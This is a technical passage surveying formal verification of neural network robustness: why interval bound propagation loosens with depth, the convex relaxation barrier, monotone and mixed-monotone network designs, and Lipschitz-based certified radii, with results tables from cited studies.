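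The loss of precision gets much worse with depth. For L layers whose hidden widths are all at least w, the ratio is at most τ(w) to the power ⌊L/2⌋. For ten layers of width 500, that is less than one in a million. Scaling the weights down doesn't help, because it shrinks both radii by the same factor. ReLUs improve the ratio for a wide two-layer network by a factor of only about √2.

Narrow layers cause a separate problem. Mao and colleagues consider projecting a high-dimensional vector onto a random k-dimensional subspace. This projection never lengthens a vector, but for k = 64 the IBP radius grows by a factor of about 41 on average, and even the smallest box around the true outputs grows by a factor of about 6. An attention head has a similar bottleneck because its value matrix maps the embedding to far fewer coordinates and its output matrix maps them back.

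### What training for tight boxes changes and costs

One remedy is to train the network so that its IBP bounds become tight. In certified training, the training program computes an upper limit on the loss over a box of inputs around each example and adjusts the weights to lower that limit. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) showed that IBP suits this task because it adds only two passes through the network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that IBP is still at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods. This is surprising because IBP gives the loosest bounds. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that explains this result by showing that tighter bounds make the training problem harder to solve.

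They prove that for linear networks, under certain conditions on the gradients, the part of the loss that comes from the box never pushes tightness down. They also measured tightness in a four-layer ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their measure applies to very small boxes around each input, where every ReLU acts as a linear function. In the table, "certified" is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proved that no perturbation of size ε changes the answer. Their own tests used the verifier MN-BaB, which is much more precise than IBP. The accuracy figures for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

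| Training method | ε | Accuracy (%) | Tightness | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD: trains on the worst perturbations an attack finds | 2/255 | 81.2 | 0.001 | – |
| COLT: certified training without IBP | 2/255 | 78.4 | 0.009 | 60.7 |
| IBP-R: IBP as a weak additional penalty | 2/255 | 78.2 | 0.033 | 62.0 |
| SABR: IBP on a small part of the box | 2/255 | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 |
| IBP on the whole box | 2/255 | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 |
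| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3 | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7 | 0.057 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4 | 0.124 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| IBP on the whole box | 8/255 | 42.2 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

IBP training raises tightness from almost zero to almost one without any explicit constraint on the signs of the weights. Compared with PGD, it lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points at ε = 2/255 and 27 at ε = 8/255. At ε = 2/255, the method with the most certified images has a tightness of only 0.033, so a network can be provably robust without tight boxes if a more precise verifier does the final proof. At ε = 8/255, the two methods with very tight boxes do best.

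Current practice reflects this difference between training and proof. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls IBP the method of choice for training, while complete verifiers split the problem into cases and use linear bounds to settle each one.

Architecture also affects how many images IBP can certify. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at ε = 2/255, and the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers. Widening the network kept increasing this share, but by less and less.

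### What no network can make intervals prove

Better training cannot remove the problem entirely. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, where the middle one belongs to a different class from the other two. The function 1 − |x| classifies them robustly at every radius below 1, with positive values for the middle point's class and negative values for the other. However, no ReLU network of any size or shape allows IBP to prove this robustness at every radius below 1.

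The proof uses the fact that a classifier robust up to radius 1 must equal zero at −1 and 1, where it changes sign. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, the IBP range for some smaller interval strictly between them already contains that output. So for some radius r < 1, the IBP range around 0 contains zero, and IBP cannot prove robustness at that radius.

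For example, a network can compute 1 − |x| as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). On the interval from −r to r, IBP bounds each ReLU between 0 and r, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r, while the true minimum is 1 − r. So IBP proves robustness around 0 only for radii below ½.

The theorem does not rule out an IBP proof at any given radius below 1. Baader and colleagues recall an earlier result that for every continuous function and every tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has IBP bounds within that tolerance on every box. A network that IBP can verify at radius 0.99 therefore exists, although it may be large and hard to find. Networks with one hidden layer are more limited. If points spaced 2 apart alternate between two classes, IBP cannot prove any such network robust at radius α for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine or more when α = ½.

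### The barrier for one neuron at a time

Zonotopes and linear bounds avoid much of this loss, but they also have a limit. Both enclose each ReLU separately. The tightest convex set around the graph of one undecided ReLU is a triangle, given by

ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Replacing every ReLU with its triangle relaxation turns verification into a linear program, and no method that relaxes ReLUs one at a time can give a tighter bound than this program. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) call this limit the convex relaxation barrier in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They prove that it also applies to the penalty method of Dvijotham and colleagues, whose best bound equals the linear program's.

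To measure how much this limit matters, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The radii they certified were only slightly larger than those from a much faster method. The smallest radii at which attacks succeeded were 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radii. The true robust radius lies between the certified radius and the attack radius, so weak attacks may explain part of the gap, but choosing the lines for each ReLU more carefully cannot close the rest.

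In the running example with ReLUs, the triangle also gives an upper limit of 2.5 instead of 2. It is also too loose for the maximum of two numbers. A network can compute max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and for inputs between 0 and 1 the triangle gives an upper limit of 1.5 instead of 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no other ReLU network for this function gives exact triangle bounds on every box, even though the function is monotone.

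A verifier can get tighter bounds by considering a neuron's inputs jointly. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) derives the tightest convex set around ReLU(w·x + b) when x lies in a box. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with inputs between 0 and 1, this set adds the upper limits x₁ and 1 − x₂. These limits give the exact maximum for both the running example and max(x₁, x₂). A neuron with many inputs may need exponentially many such inequalities, but a linear-time algorithm can find one that a given point violates, so the bound can still be computed in polynomial time. The improvement over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

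Treating all the neurons of a layer jointly does not make the bounds exact either. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example in which the first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point (1, 1) halfway between them. Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains the third. If the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, the true minimum is 1, but the relaxation gives 0. Scaling up the last layer's weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several layers at once doesn't remove the problem unless the verifier relaxes the whole network as a single function. Splitting the input set into cases can restore exactness, but like complete verification, it takes exponential time in the worst case.

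### Tracking two runs at once

Recent work with zonotopes extends shared noise terms to pairs of inputs. Athavale and colleagues verify global robustness, which concerns all pairs x and x′ in a large region that differ by at most ε in each coordinate. No useful classifier can give both inputs the same class in every such pair, because some pairs have inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary. The property therefore covers only pairs in which the classifier's confidence on x exceeds a threshold. A weaker version covers only pairs in which its confidence exceeds the threshold on both inputs.

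Pushing two separate zonotopes through the network would lose the information that x and x′ are close. For a coordinate with centre c and radius r, the method instead writes

x = c + (r − ε/2)e₁ + (ε/2)e₂
x′ = c + (r − ε/2)e₁ + (ε/2)e₃.

The difference is (ε/2)(e₂ − e₃), which never exceeds ε in size. A third zonotope carries this difference through the network alongside the other two. Subtracting the two outputs instead would be less precise, because each undecided ReLU adds a different noise term to each run and these terms do not cancel. In the paper's small example, subtraction gives a difference between −1 and 1 even when both inputs are identical, whereas the third zonotope gives exactly 0.

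The earlier method for this property handled only networks with up to 15 ReLUs. The new one verified a network with 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs in under three seconds, for ε = 0.001 and confidence thresholds from 0.6 upwards. A network with only 80 ReLUs timed out after two hours at thresholds up to 0.8, so size was not the main difficulty. The larger network had been trained with a penalty on the sizes of its weights, which is known to make verification easier. At ε = 0.01, even the larger network could be verified only at a threshold of 0.99, or 0.9 for the weaker property.

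Other researchers have used zonotopes to represent errors inside the network instead of changes to its input. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the effect of storing numbers at lower precision. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) covers manufacturing differences in analog hardware, using a kind of zonotope in which noise terms can be multiplied together.

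### What a constrained layer would have to supply

To keep boxes precise, a constrained layer would have to prevent contributions of opposite sign from cancelling, and constraining only one of two adjacent layers doesn't do this. In the first example, the map y = h₁ + h₂ has only positive weights, yet IBP doubles the range because the map before it has weights of both signs. IBP also loses precision when the monotone map comes first. If h₁ and h₂ both equal x₁ + x₂ and y = h₁ − h₂, then y is always zero, but IBP gives a range of −4 to 4. A monotone sublayer has exact limits on any box it receives, so no precision is lost inside it, but precision is still lost at its borders, where a box replaces the true set of values.

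A Lipschitz constant L would instead cap the growth of the set, however many cancelling paths the sublayer contains. The verifier can then skip the steps inside the sublayer and multiply the radius of the input ball by L. If L is close to 1, this prevents the exponential growth that IBP produces in deep random networks. However, the resulting ball has the same radius in every direction, even where the output hardly changes.

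If a sublayer computed a convex function, any single tangent to that function would be a linear lower bound for the entire sublayer, without a separate line for each ReLU. An upper bound is harder to find, as we saw with the maximum cut network.

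## What does a monotone sublayer buy?

A monotone function takes its smallest and largest values on a box at two opposite corners. A verifier can therefore find the exact range of every output by running the function twice, so monotonicity needs the least computation of the three constraints. However, the result is no longer exact when the network subtracts one monotone output from another, as a classifier does whenever it compares two classes.

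### Two corners instead of propagation

Suppose the box contains every x with l ≤ x ≤ u in each coordinate. If f is monotone, then

f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u).

Both l and u belong to the input box, so f reaches these two limits, and no smaller box can contain all the outputs. This holds for an input box of any width and a network of any depth. If f decreases in some inputs and increases in the others, the verifier swaps the lower and upper limits of the inputs in which f decreases.

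When a function is monotone in only some of its inputs, the verifier can fix those inputs at their upper or lower limits and search only over the rest. For example, if f(a, b) rises in a, its largest value on the box is the largest value of f(u_a, b) as b varies, where u_a is the upper limit of a. This can save a lot of work, since algorithms such as the one that lists linear regions take time exponential in the number of inputs.

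When all weights are non-negative, IBP finds the same limits. In its formula |W| is then equal to W, so a linear layer turns the limits l and u into Wl + b and Wu + b. A non-decreasing activation σ turns them into σ(l) and σ(u). At every layer, IBP therefore computes the same values as running the network once on the lower corner and once on the upper corner, so it ends at f(l) and f(u).

The range is exact for each output separately, but the box still does not record how the outputs depend on one another.

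### The verifier has to use the monotonicity

Because max(x₁, x₂) is monotone, its values at two corners of an input box give its exact range. For inputs between 0 and 1, the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the range 0 to 1. Standard bounds do not always give the exact range. Baader and colleagues proved that no method that relaxes one neuron at a time can do so for max on every box, whichever ReLU network computes the function.

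Their proof looks closely at the diagonal x₁ = x₂, where the function has its bend. A finite network has finitely many linear pieces. Near some point on the diagonal, every ReLU therefore either keeps its sign or switches exactly at the diagonal. In that neighbourhood one can replace the whole network, however deep, with

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + α ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

without loosening its triangle bounds. After shifting and rescaling the neighbourhood, this expression equals the maximum only if b = 0, w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 and α = 1. That is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the usual network for the maximum, whose upper limit is too high. The problem starts at two inputs. For a single input, Baader and colleagues build every monotone piecewise linear function out of small steps that even IBP bounds exactly.

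The verifier loses precision because the network computes the maximum through a subtraction. A verifier that treats max as one monotone operation gets the exact range by taking the larger of the two lower limits and the larger of the two upper limits. Mao and colleagues' work on multi-neuron relaxations also obtains the exact range, for any number of inputs, by relaxing each ReLU jointly with the inputs to its layer. But this requires solving linear programs, while the monotone approach needs only two forward passes.

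The same gap appears in networks that are monotone despite having weights of both signs. One such design computes λ(x₁ + … + x_n) + h(x), where h has a Lipschitz constant of at most λ in the 1-norm. Raising an input by t adds λt to the first term and lowers h by at most λt, so the sum never falls. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, subtracted one such network from another and bounded the difference using both IBP and corner evaluations. With two layers, the IBP range was 1.49 times as wide as the range from corner evaluations, and with eight layers it was 1.15 times as wide.

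To use the corners, a verifier needs a guarantee that the network is monotone. Non-negative weights provide one immediately. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that, for an arbitrary trained network, checking monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying robustness. With sigmoid activations, checking monotonicity is at least as hard as deciding whether a polynomial condition holds for all real numbers. Complete monotonicity checkers therefore handle only piecewise linear networks.

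### Proving monotonicity block by block

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, developed a checker of this kind. For a two-layer network

f(x) = Σ_i a_i ReLU(w_i · x + b_i),

the slope with respect to input j is the sum of a_i w_ij over the active ReLUs. The network is monotone in that input if the sum is non-negative for every pattern of active ReLUs that occurs in the box. The checker gives each ReLU an on/off variable, ties it to the input by linear constraints, and asks a solver for the smallest possible slope. This can take exponential time. A solver that stops early still returns a valid lower limit on the slope, however, and if that limit is non-negative, the proof is complete.

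The check accepts functions that requiring non-negative weights would exclude. For example, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a negative weight but is still monotone, because its slope with respect to x₂ is 1 when the ReLU is inactive and 0 when it is active.

A deeper network would need too many on/off variables, so Liu and colleagues cut it into blocks of two layers and certify each block. If every block is monotone, so is the whole network. But a monotone network can contain blocks that aren't monotone. If the first block computes −x and the second changes the sign again, the network returns x, which is monotone, but a block-by-block check can't certify it. Liu and colleagues therefore train each block to be monotone by penalizing negative slopes at randomly drawn points. If a block fails the check, they multiply the penalty by ten and train again. Blocks of one layer would be easier to check, but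 the check would only compare signs of weights, and the network would lose much of its flexibility.

The resulting networks make real use of negative weights. In one of them, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from monotone inputs to the output had a negative product of weights. On such a network, IBP would add up contributions that cancel, while evaluating the network at the corners of the box still gives the exact range for the certified inputs. Monotonicity also has to be proved only once, and the proof then applies to every box within the region it covers.

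Size is the main obstacle to proving that a trained network is monotone. Checking a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons took less than four seconds on a 48-core machine, but Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical with around 1,000 on/off variables. The feed-forward sublayers of large language models have many thousands of hidden units, so building monotonicity into them is more realistic than proving it after training.

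### Subtracting two monotone scores

Suppose all the class scores of a classifier are monotone. To prove that class y stays ahead of class j, the verifier needs a lower bound on the margin F_y(x) − F_j(x). The corners give

F_y(l) − F_j(u).

This bound is sound, but it combines the score of y at one corner with the score of j at the opposite corner, and no single input is at both corners. For example, if F_y(x) = x + 0.5 and F_j(x) = x, with x between 0 and 1, the margin is always 0.5, but the bound is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the proof fails.

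If both scores are weighted sums of the same monotone features h_k, subtracting the weights first helps. The margin is then

Σ_k (w_yk − w_jk) h_k(x),

plus a constant. The verifier evaluates h_k at l where the difference of weights is positive and at u where it is negative. In the example the two weights cancel and the bound is exactly 0.5. The bound can still be loose when different features rise together, because it places one at its lowest value and the other at its highest.

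The corners are exact again if the margin itself is monotone, as when a lender rejects every applicant whose monotone risk score exceeds a threshold. Classes with a natural order, such as low, medium and high risk, can also be arranged so that each margin only rises or only falls. Most image and text classes have no such order.

No efficient method can be exact for every pair of monotone scores unless P = NP. The maximum cut network from the hardness proof shows why, because

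|x_i − x_j| = max(x_i, x_j) − min(x_i, x_j).

Suppose each vertex of a graph has a value between 0 and 1, and each edge contributes the larger of its two endpoint values minus the smaller. The sum over all edges is a difference of two monotone functions, and its largest value is the size of the graph's maximum cut. For a triangle, bounding the two functions separately, using their values at all zeros and all ones, gives a range of −3 to 3 for the difference, while the true range is 0 to 2.

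Subtraction brings back not only the hardness but also the full flexibility of ordinary networks. Hertrich and Loho (2024), in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, study maxout networks, in which each neuron returns the largest of several weighted sums. ReLU networks are a special case. They prove that every maxout network is the difference of two monotone maxout networks, each with as many neurons as the original. For a single ReLU, the decomposition is

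ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) − x₂.

Assuming that the scores are monotone therefore says very little about their margin.

### Training a network as a difference

Fingerhut and colleagues accept the subtraction and train the network to keep the resulting bound tight. Their network is

Φ(x) = Φ₊(x) − Φ₋(x),

where both subnetworks have non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations. Such a function is mixed-monotone. One can write it as d(x, x), where

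d(x₁, x₂) = Φ₊(x₁) − Φ₋(x₂)

rises in its first argument and falls in its second. For an input box from l to u, the output lies in the enclosure

[Φ₊(l) − Φ₋(u), Φ₊(u) − Φ₋(l)].

Computing the enclosure takes one run of the network at each corner. IBP returns the same enclosure, as the induction above shows for each subnetwork, so the architecture does not give tighter bounds than IBP. Its advantage is that the enclosure's width is a simple function of the weights, so training can reduce the width directly.

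The width depends on how the function is split. Take f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Two possible splits are:

| Φ₊(x) | Φ₋(x) | Enclosure | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 max(x − 1, 0) | [−2, 2] | [0, 1] |
| min(x, 1) | max(x − 1, 0) | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |

In the first split, both subnetworks keep rising after x = 1. Part of this growth cancels in the function but still widens the enclosure. The second split avoids this extra width, and no other split gives a tighter enclosure.

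To prove this, Fingerhut and colleagues use total variation, which adds up all the rises and falls of a function. For several inputs, they consider chains x₀ ≤ x₁ ≤ … ≤ x_p inside the box, each point at least as large as the one before in every coordinate. The total variation is the largest possible value, or the limit of the possible values, of

Σ_k |Φ(x_k) − Φ(x_(k−1))|.

Neither subnetwork can fall along a chain, so each term is at most the growth of Φ₊ plus the growth of Φ₋ over that step. Adding up the steps gives

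total variation ≤ [Φ₊(u) − Φ₊(l)] + [Φ₋(u) − Φ₋(l)],

and the right-hand side is exactly the width of the enclosure. Some pair of monotone functions always reaches this limit. If V(x) is the total variation on the box from l to x, the pair is

Φ₊ = ½(V + Φ) and Φ₋ = ½(V − Φ).

The function in the example rises by 1 and falls by 1, so the enclosure is at least 2 wide, although the true range has width 1. A verifier can remove the remaining error by cutting the interval at x = 1 and using the second split, which then gives exactly [0, 1] on each half. The first split still gives [−1, 2] on the right half.

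To train the network, Fingerhut and colleagues minimize the squared prediction error plus β times the width of the enclosure on a box around the training input. Each evaluation needs three forward passes, one for the prediction and two for the corners, so training takes only a constant factor more compute than usual.

### What the experiments measured

The tests cover small regression and control problems. In one, the network learns the curve sin x + 0.3 sin 3x + 0.05x from a single input. In two others, it predicts the motion of a pendulum and the water levels in two connected tanks. The subnetworks have 32 neurons per hidden layer. The next table gives R² without the width penalty. R² is the share of the variation in the target that the network explains.

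| Task | Layers | Unconstrained network | Difference of monotone networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 2 | 0.9837 | 0.9858 |
| Curve | 4 | 0.9998 | 0.9895 |
| Curve | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.9964 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 0.9942 | 0.9878 |
| Pendulum | 8 | 0.9931 | 0.9868 |
| Tanks | 3 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 |
| Tanks | 8 | 0.9985 | 0.9984 |

The loss of accuracy is small. This fits Hertrich and Loho's result that differences of monotone networks are as general as ordinary networks.

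Fingerhut and colleagues measured tightness by dividing the width of each enclosure by the width of the range they found by sampling inputs, so a ratio of 1 is ideal. The comparison below uses the curve and boxes of radius 0.05, again without the penalty. All methods bound the same networks. α-CROWN is a version of CROWN that repeatedly adjusts the slopes of its lower lines to tighten the final bound.

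| Layers | Two corners | Zonotope | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.004 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

Zonotopes and CROWN lose precision with depth, while the two corner runs do badly on shallow networks but well on deep ones. At eight layers, the corner runs give bounds 5.1% wider than α-CROWN's. They took 0.21 milliseconds, compared with 54 milliseconds for CROWN and 4.3 seconds for α-CROWN. IBP took about eleven times as long as the corner runs to produce the same bounds, but the measurements do not separate the time the method itself takes from software overhead.

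The poor results on shallow networks come mostly from wasteful splits, which the penalty removes. For three-layer networks on the curve, raising β from 0 to 0.05 reduced the ratio from 1.82 to 1.004, while R² rose from 0.985 to 0.988. Since the total variation is never smaller than the range, the enclosure is within 0.5% of its theoretical minimum. A ratio this close to 1 also suggests that few test boxes contained a turning point of the curve, because the enclosure must be wider than the range on any box that does. Too strong a penalty flattens the function. At β = 1, R² fell to 0.939 on the curve and 0.865 on the tanks.

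With 20 inputs, where both networks were accurate, the ratio was 1.07 for the corners and 1.77 for zonotopes, which were applied to a different, unconstrained network. With 100 inputs, the ratios were 1.17 and 360, but the unconstrained network was so inaccurate that Fingerhut and colleagues exclude it from their comparisons. A further limitation is that only two of the inputs affect the target nonlinearly.

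The method works best when the problem is nearly monotone. With a constant inflow, more water in either tank now never means less water later, so the next state is a monotone function of the current one, but the change in the water levels need not be. At eight layers, the ratio was 1.08 for networks that predict the next state and 1.37 for networks that predict the change. None of the experiments involves classification, images or attention, so they do not show how wide the enclosures would be for a function with thousands of inputs and many turning points.

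### What monotone networks cannot compute

Without subtraction, the corners give exact bounds, but the network can represent far fewer functions. Combining non-negative weights with ReLU is especially restrictive. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* that raising the inputs to such a network never lowers any of its slopes. The maximum of two numbers violates this condition. At (0.5, 0.2) its slopes are 1 and 0, because only the first input matters. At (0.6, 0.9), where both inputs are larger, they are 0 and 1, so the first slope has fallen. No network of this kind can approximate the maximum arbitrarily well, because the average error on the unit square stays above a fixed positive constant at every width and depth.

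Even a function that these networks can compute may require many more layers. Bakaev and colleagues define m₀ = 0 and

m_n = ReLU(x_n + m_(n−1)).

A network with non-negative weights needs n layers of ReLUs to compute m_n. Two layers are enough if the weights are unrestricted, although the network may have to be very wide.

Max units remove the first obstacle, but a monotone network may still have to be very large. The maximum weight matching problem is to choose edges of a graph that share no vertices and have the largest possible total weight. This largest total is a monotone and convex function of the edge weights, and a standard algorithm finds it in polynomial time. Hertrich and Loho prove that a monotone maxout network computing this function needs a number of neurons exponential in the number of vertices. It is still unknown whether unrestricted networks also need that many.

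Other designs can approximate every monotone function, including non-convex ones. Min-max networks take the minimum of the linear functions in each group, then the maximum across groups. Lattice networks interpolate between values in a table whose entries never decrease as a monotone input increases. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) takes the minimum of several monotone networks that each receive one number computed from the input. It uses the result as a barrier certificate, a function that proves a controlled system never reaches an unsafe state. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) does similar work with ordinary non-negative weights.

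Sartor and colleagues get the same generality from simpler parts. A ReLU followed by its mirror image, −ReLU(−x), can form a steep step, and combinations of steps can approximate any monotone function. They prove that four layers are enough. Networks with ReLU and only non-positive weights also work, because two sign changes in a row preserve the order and turn every other ReLU into its mirror image. In a third version, each layer computes

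W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where W⁺ and W⁻ contain the positive and negative entries of an unrestricted matrix. Both terms rise with x, so training needs no constraint on the weights.

IBP remains exact for all three versions. The ReLU versions can approximate the maximum of two numbers as closely as desired but never compute it exactly. If one of them did, it would be a ReLU network with exact IBP bounds for this function, which the theorem of Baader and colleagues rules out.

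Sartor and colleagues compared several designs on standard data sets. COMPAS covers repeat offences, the blog data cover comment counts, and the loan data cover defaults.

| Design | COMPAS accuracy (%) | Blog error (RMSE) | Loan accuracy (%) | Heart disease accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights with sigmoid | 69.3 | 0.154 | 65.2 | 89 |
| Lattice network | 67.9 | 0.161 | 65.1 | 86 |
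| Min-max network | 67.8 | 0.163 | 64.9 | 75 |
| Certified network of Liu and colleagues | 68.8 | 0.159 | 65.2 | – |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5 | 0.149 | 65.4 | 94 |

In their tests, Liu and colleagues had found non-negative weights clearly worse than certification on COMPAS, with 67.3% accuracy against 68.8%. The sigmoid version in the table reverses that order, so non-negative weights alone did not cause the earlier gap. The table has no unconstrained network, so it doesn't show how much monotonicity itself reduces accuracy. It is also a mild test, since only 4 of the 13 COMPAS inputs and 2 of the 13 heart disease inputs have to be monotone. A fully monotone feed-forward sublayer would have to be monotone in every coordinate.

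In a partly constrained network, an unconstrained linear map in front of the monotone sublayer can restore the lost flexibility. It can supply every input twice, as x and as −x. The function

g(x, z) = Φ₊(x) − Φ₋(−z)

is monotone in both arguments, yet g(x, −x) equals Φ₊(x) − Φ₋(x), which can rise and fall freely. But a box at the border between the two parts does not record that z = −x. The exact range of g on that box runs from Φ₊(l) − Φ₋(u) to Φ₊(u) − Φ₋(l), which is the same enclosure as for the difference network and just as loose.

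## What does a Lipschitz sublayer buy?

Monotone scores are easy to bound individually, but the difference between two of them is harder to bound. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the vector of scores can change for a given change in the input, and therefore how much the difference between any two scores can change. A verifier can use this constant and the margin of a prediction to compute a radius around the input within which the prediction can't change. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so a designer can control it one layer at a time. In most trained networks this product is far too large to be useful, so much of the research tries to shrink it or replace it with a tighter bound.

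### From a margin to a radius

Suppose the score vector F has Lipschitz constant L in the 2-norm, and the classifier puts x in class y. Moving the input by δ moves F by at most L‖δ‖. The lead of class y over class j is the dot product of F with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so the lead changes by at most √2·L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as

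‖δ‖ < (F_y(x) − max_(j≠y) F_j(x)) / (√2·L).

In the ∞-norm the factor √2 becomes 2, because one score can fall by L‖δ‖ while the other rises by the same amount. Once L is known, certifying an input requires only one run of the network to compute the margin.

Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. A standard network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 reduces it to zero, so its Lipschitz constant near this image must be at least 10.2/(√2 · 0.07), or roughly 100. Its large margin therefore does not by itself indicate robustness. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34.

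The certificate improves if the last layer is linear. The lead of class y over class j is then (w_y − w_j) · h plus a constant, where h is the output of the earlier layers. If the earlier layers have Lipschitz constant K, a perturbation δ changes the lead by at most K‖w_y − w_j‖·‖δ‖. This is the exact formula for a linear classifier, applied to a ball that the earlier layers have enlarged by a factor of at most K. The bound is never looser than the general formula with the last layer's spectral norm, and is much tighter when the two classes have similar weights.

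### One number for each part

Besides the rules for layers in sequence and for residual connections, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves one for two parts that read the same input and have their outputs concatenated. If the parts have constants a and b, the result has a constant of at most √(a² + b²) in the 2-norm, so constants of 3 and 4 give at most 5. A designer can replace one part and update the bound without re-examining the others.

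The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so errors in them multiply too. For example, earlier papers gave the sigmoid a constant of 1, but Luo and colleagues confirm that the exact value is ¼. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, this correction lowers the product by a factor of about a million.

Constraining only some layers increases the certified radius by the same factor that it reduces the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. Ten layers with constant 3 have a product of 59,049. If a designer limits five of them to 1, the product falls to 243, so the certified radius for the same margin is 243 times larger. It is still 243 times smaller than if all ten layers had constant 1.

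If one part of a network has no finite Lipschitz constant, the product of the constants gives no finite bound, however small the others are. For example, moving the input of x² from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1, but moving it from 1,000 to 1,001 changes the output by 2,001, and the change grows without limit. Standard attention also has no finite constant over all inputs. Bounding the input can fix this, since x² has constant 2B when x lies between −B and B. An unconstrained part may therefore need bounds on its input before the other parts' Lipschitz constants become useful.

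### Why the product is usually too large

The product is exact only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the layers before it have already stretched most. This rarely happens. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they return their input unchanged and have constant 1. ReLUs widen the gap, because an inactive ReLU blocks changes that the product is calculated as if it let through.

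The gap can be very large in deep networks. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) generated a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons. The product of its layers' constants was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the norm of its gradient at a chosen input was 0.0015. Judged by the product alone, the network would seem extremely sensitive, but its output is almost flat at that input. The gradient only describes that one point, so the constant over a larger region may be higher.

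### Carrying a ball beside the box

A verifier can use the Lipschitz constants together with interval bounds. It starts with a box and a ball that both contain the input set, with the ball centred on that set. IBP carries the box through the network. For the ball, the verifier passes the centre through each layer and multiplies the radius by that layer's constant. Every coordinate of a point in the ball is within one radius of the same coordinate of the centre, so the ball also limits each neuron's value. After each layer, the verifier can keep the tighter limits for each neuron and continue IBP from there.

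A rotation of the plane by 45° shows what the ball contributes. It maps (x₁, x₂) to

((x₁ − x₂)/√2, (x₁ + x₂)/√2).

If both inputs to a 45° rotation have radius r, IBP gives each output a radius of 2r/√2 = √2·r. After ten such rotations, the IBP radius is 32r. Rotations preserve distances, so their Lipschitz constant is 1. The original box fits inside a ball of radius √2·r, and the ball keeps this radius throughout, so every coordinate stays within √2·r of the centre. Ten rotations add up to 450°, or one and a quarter turns, which maps the original box onto itself. The true radius is therefore r, and IBP's tightness, as Mao and colleagues define it, is 1/32.

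The box is better than the ball when a layer shrinks only some coordinates. A layer that keeps x₁ and divides x₂ by 100 has Lipschitz constant 1, so the ball doesn't shrink, but the box becomes 100 times narrower in the second coordinate.

The intersection can also give a tighter bound than either set alone. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and (x₁, x₂) lies in a ball of radius 1.2 around zero. The box limits 3x₁ + x₂ to at most 4, and the ball limits it to at most about 3.79. The largest value on the intersection is about 3.66, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ ≈ 0.66.

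*Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method of this kind, box constrained propagation, which bounds the final scores over the intersection of a ball and a box. Huang, Zhang and colleagues consider its improvement limited because the ball still grows by constants that must hold for every possible input.

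### The cost of turning a box into a ball

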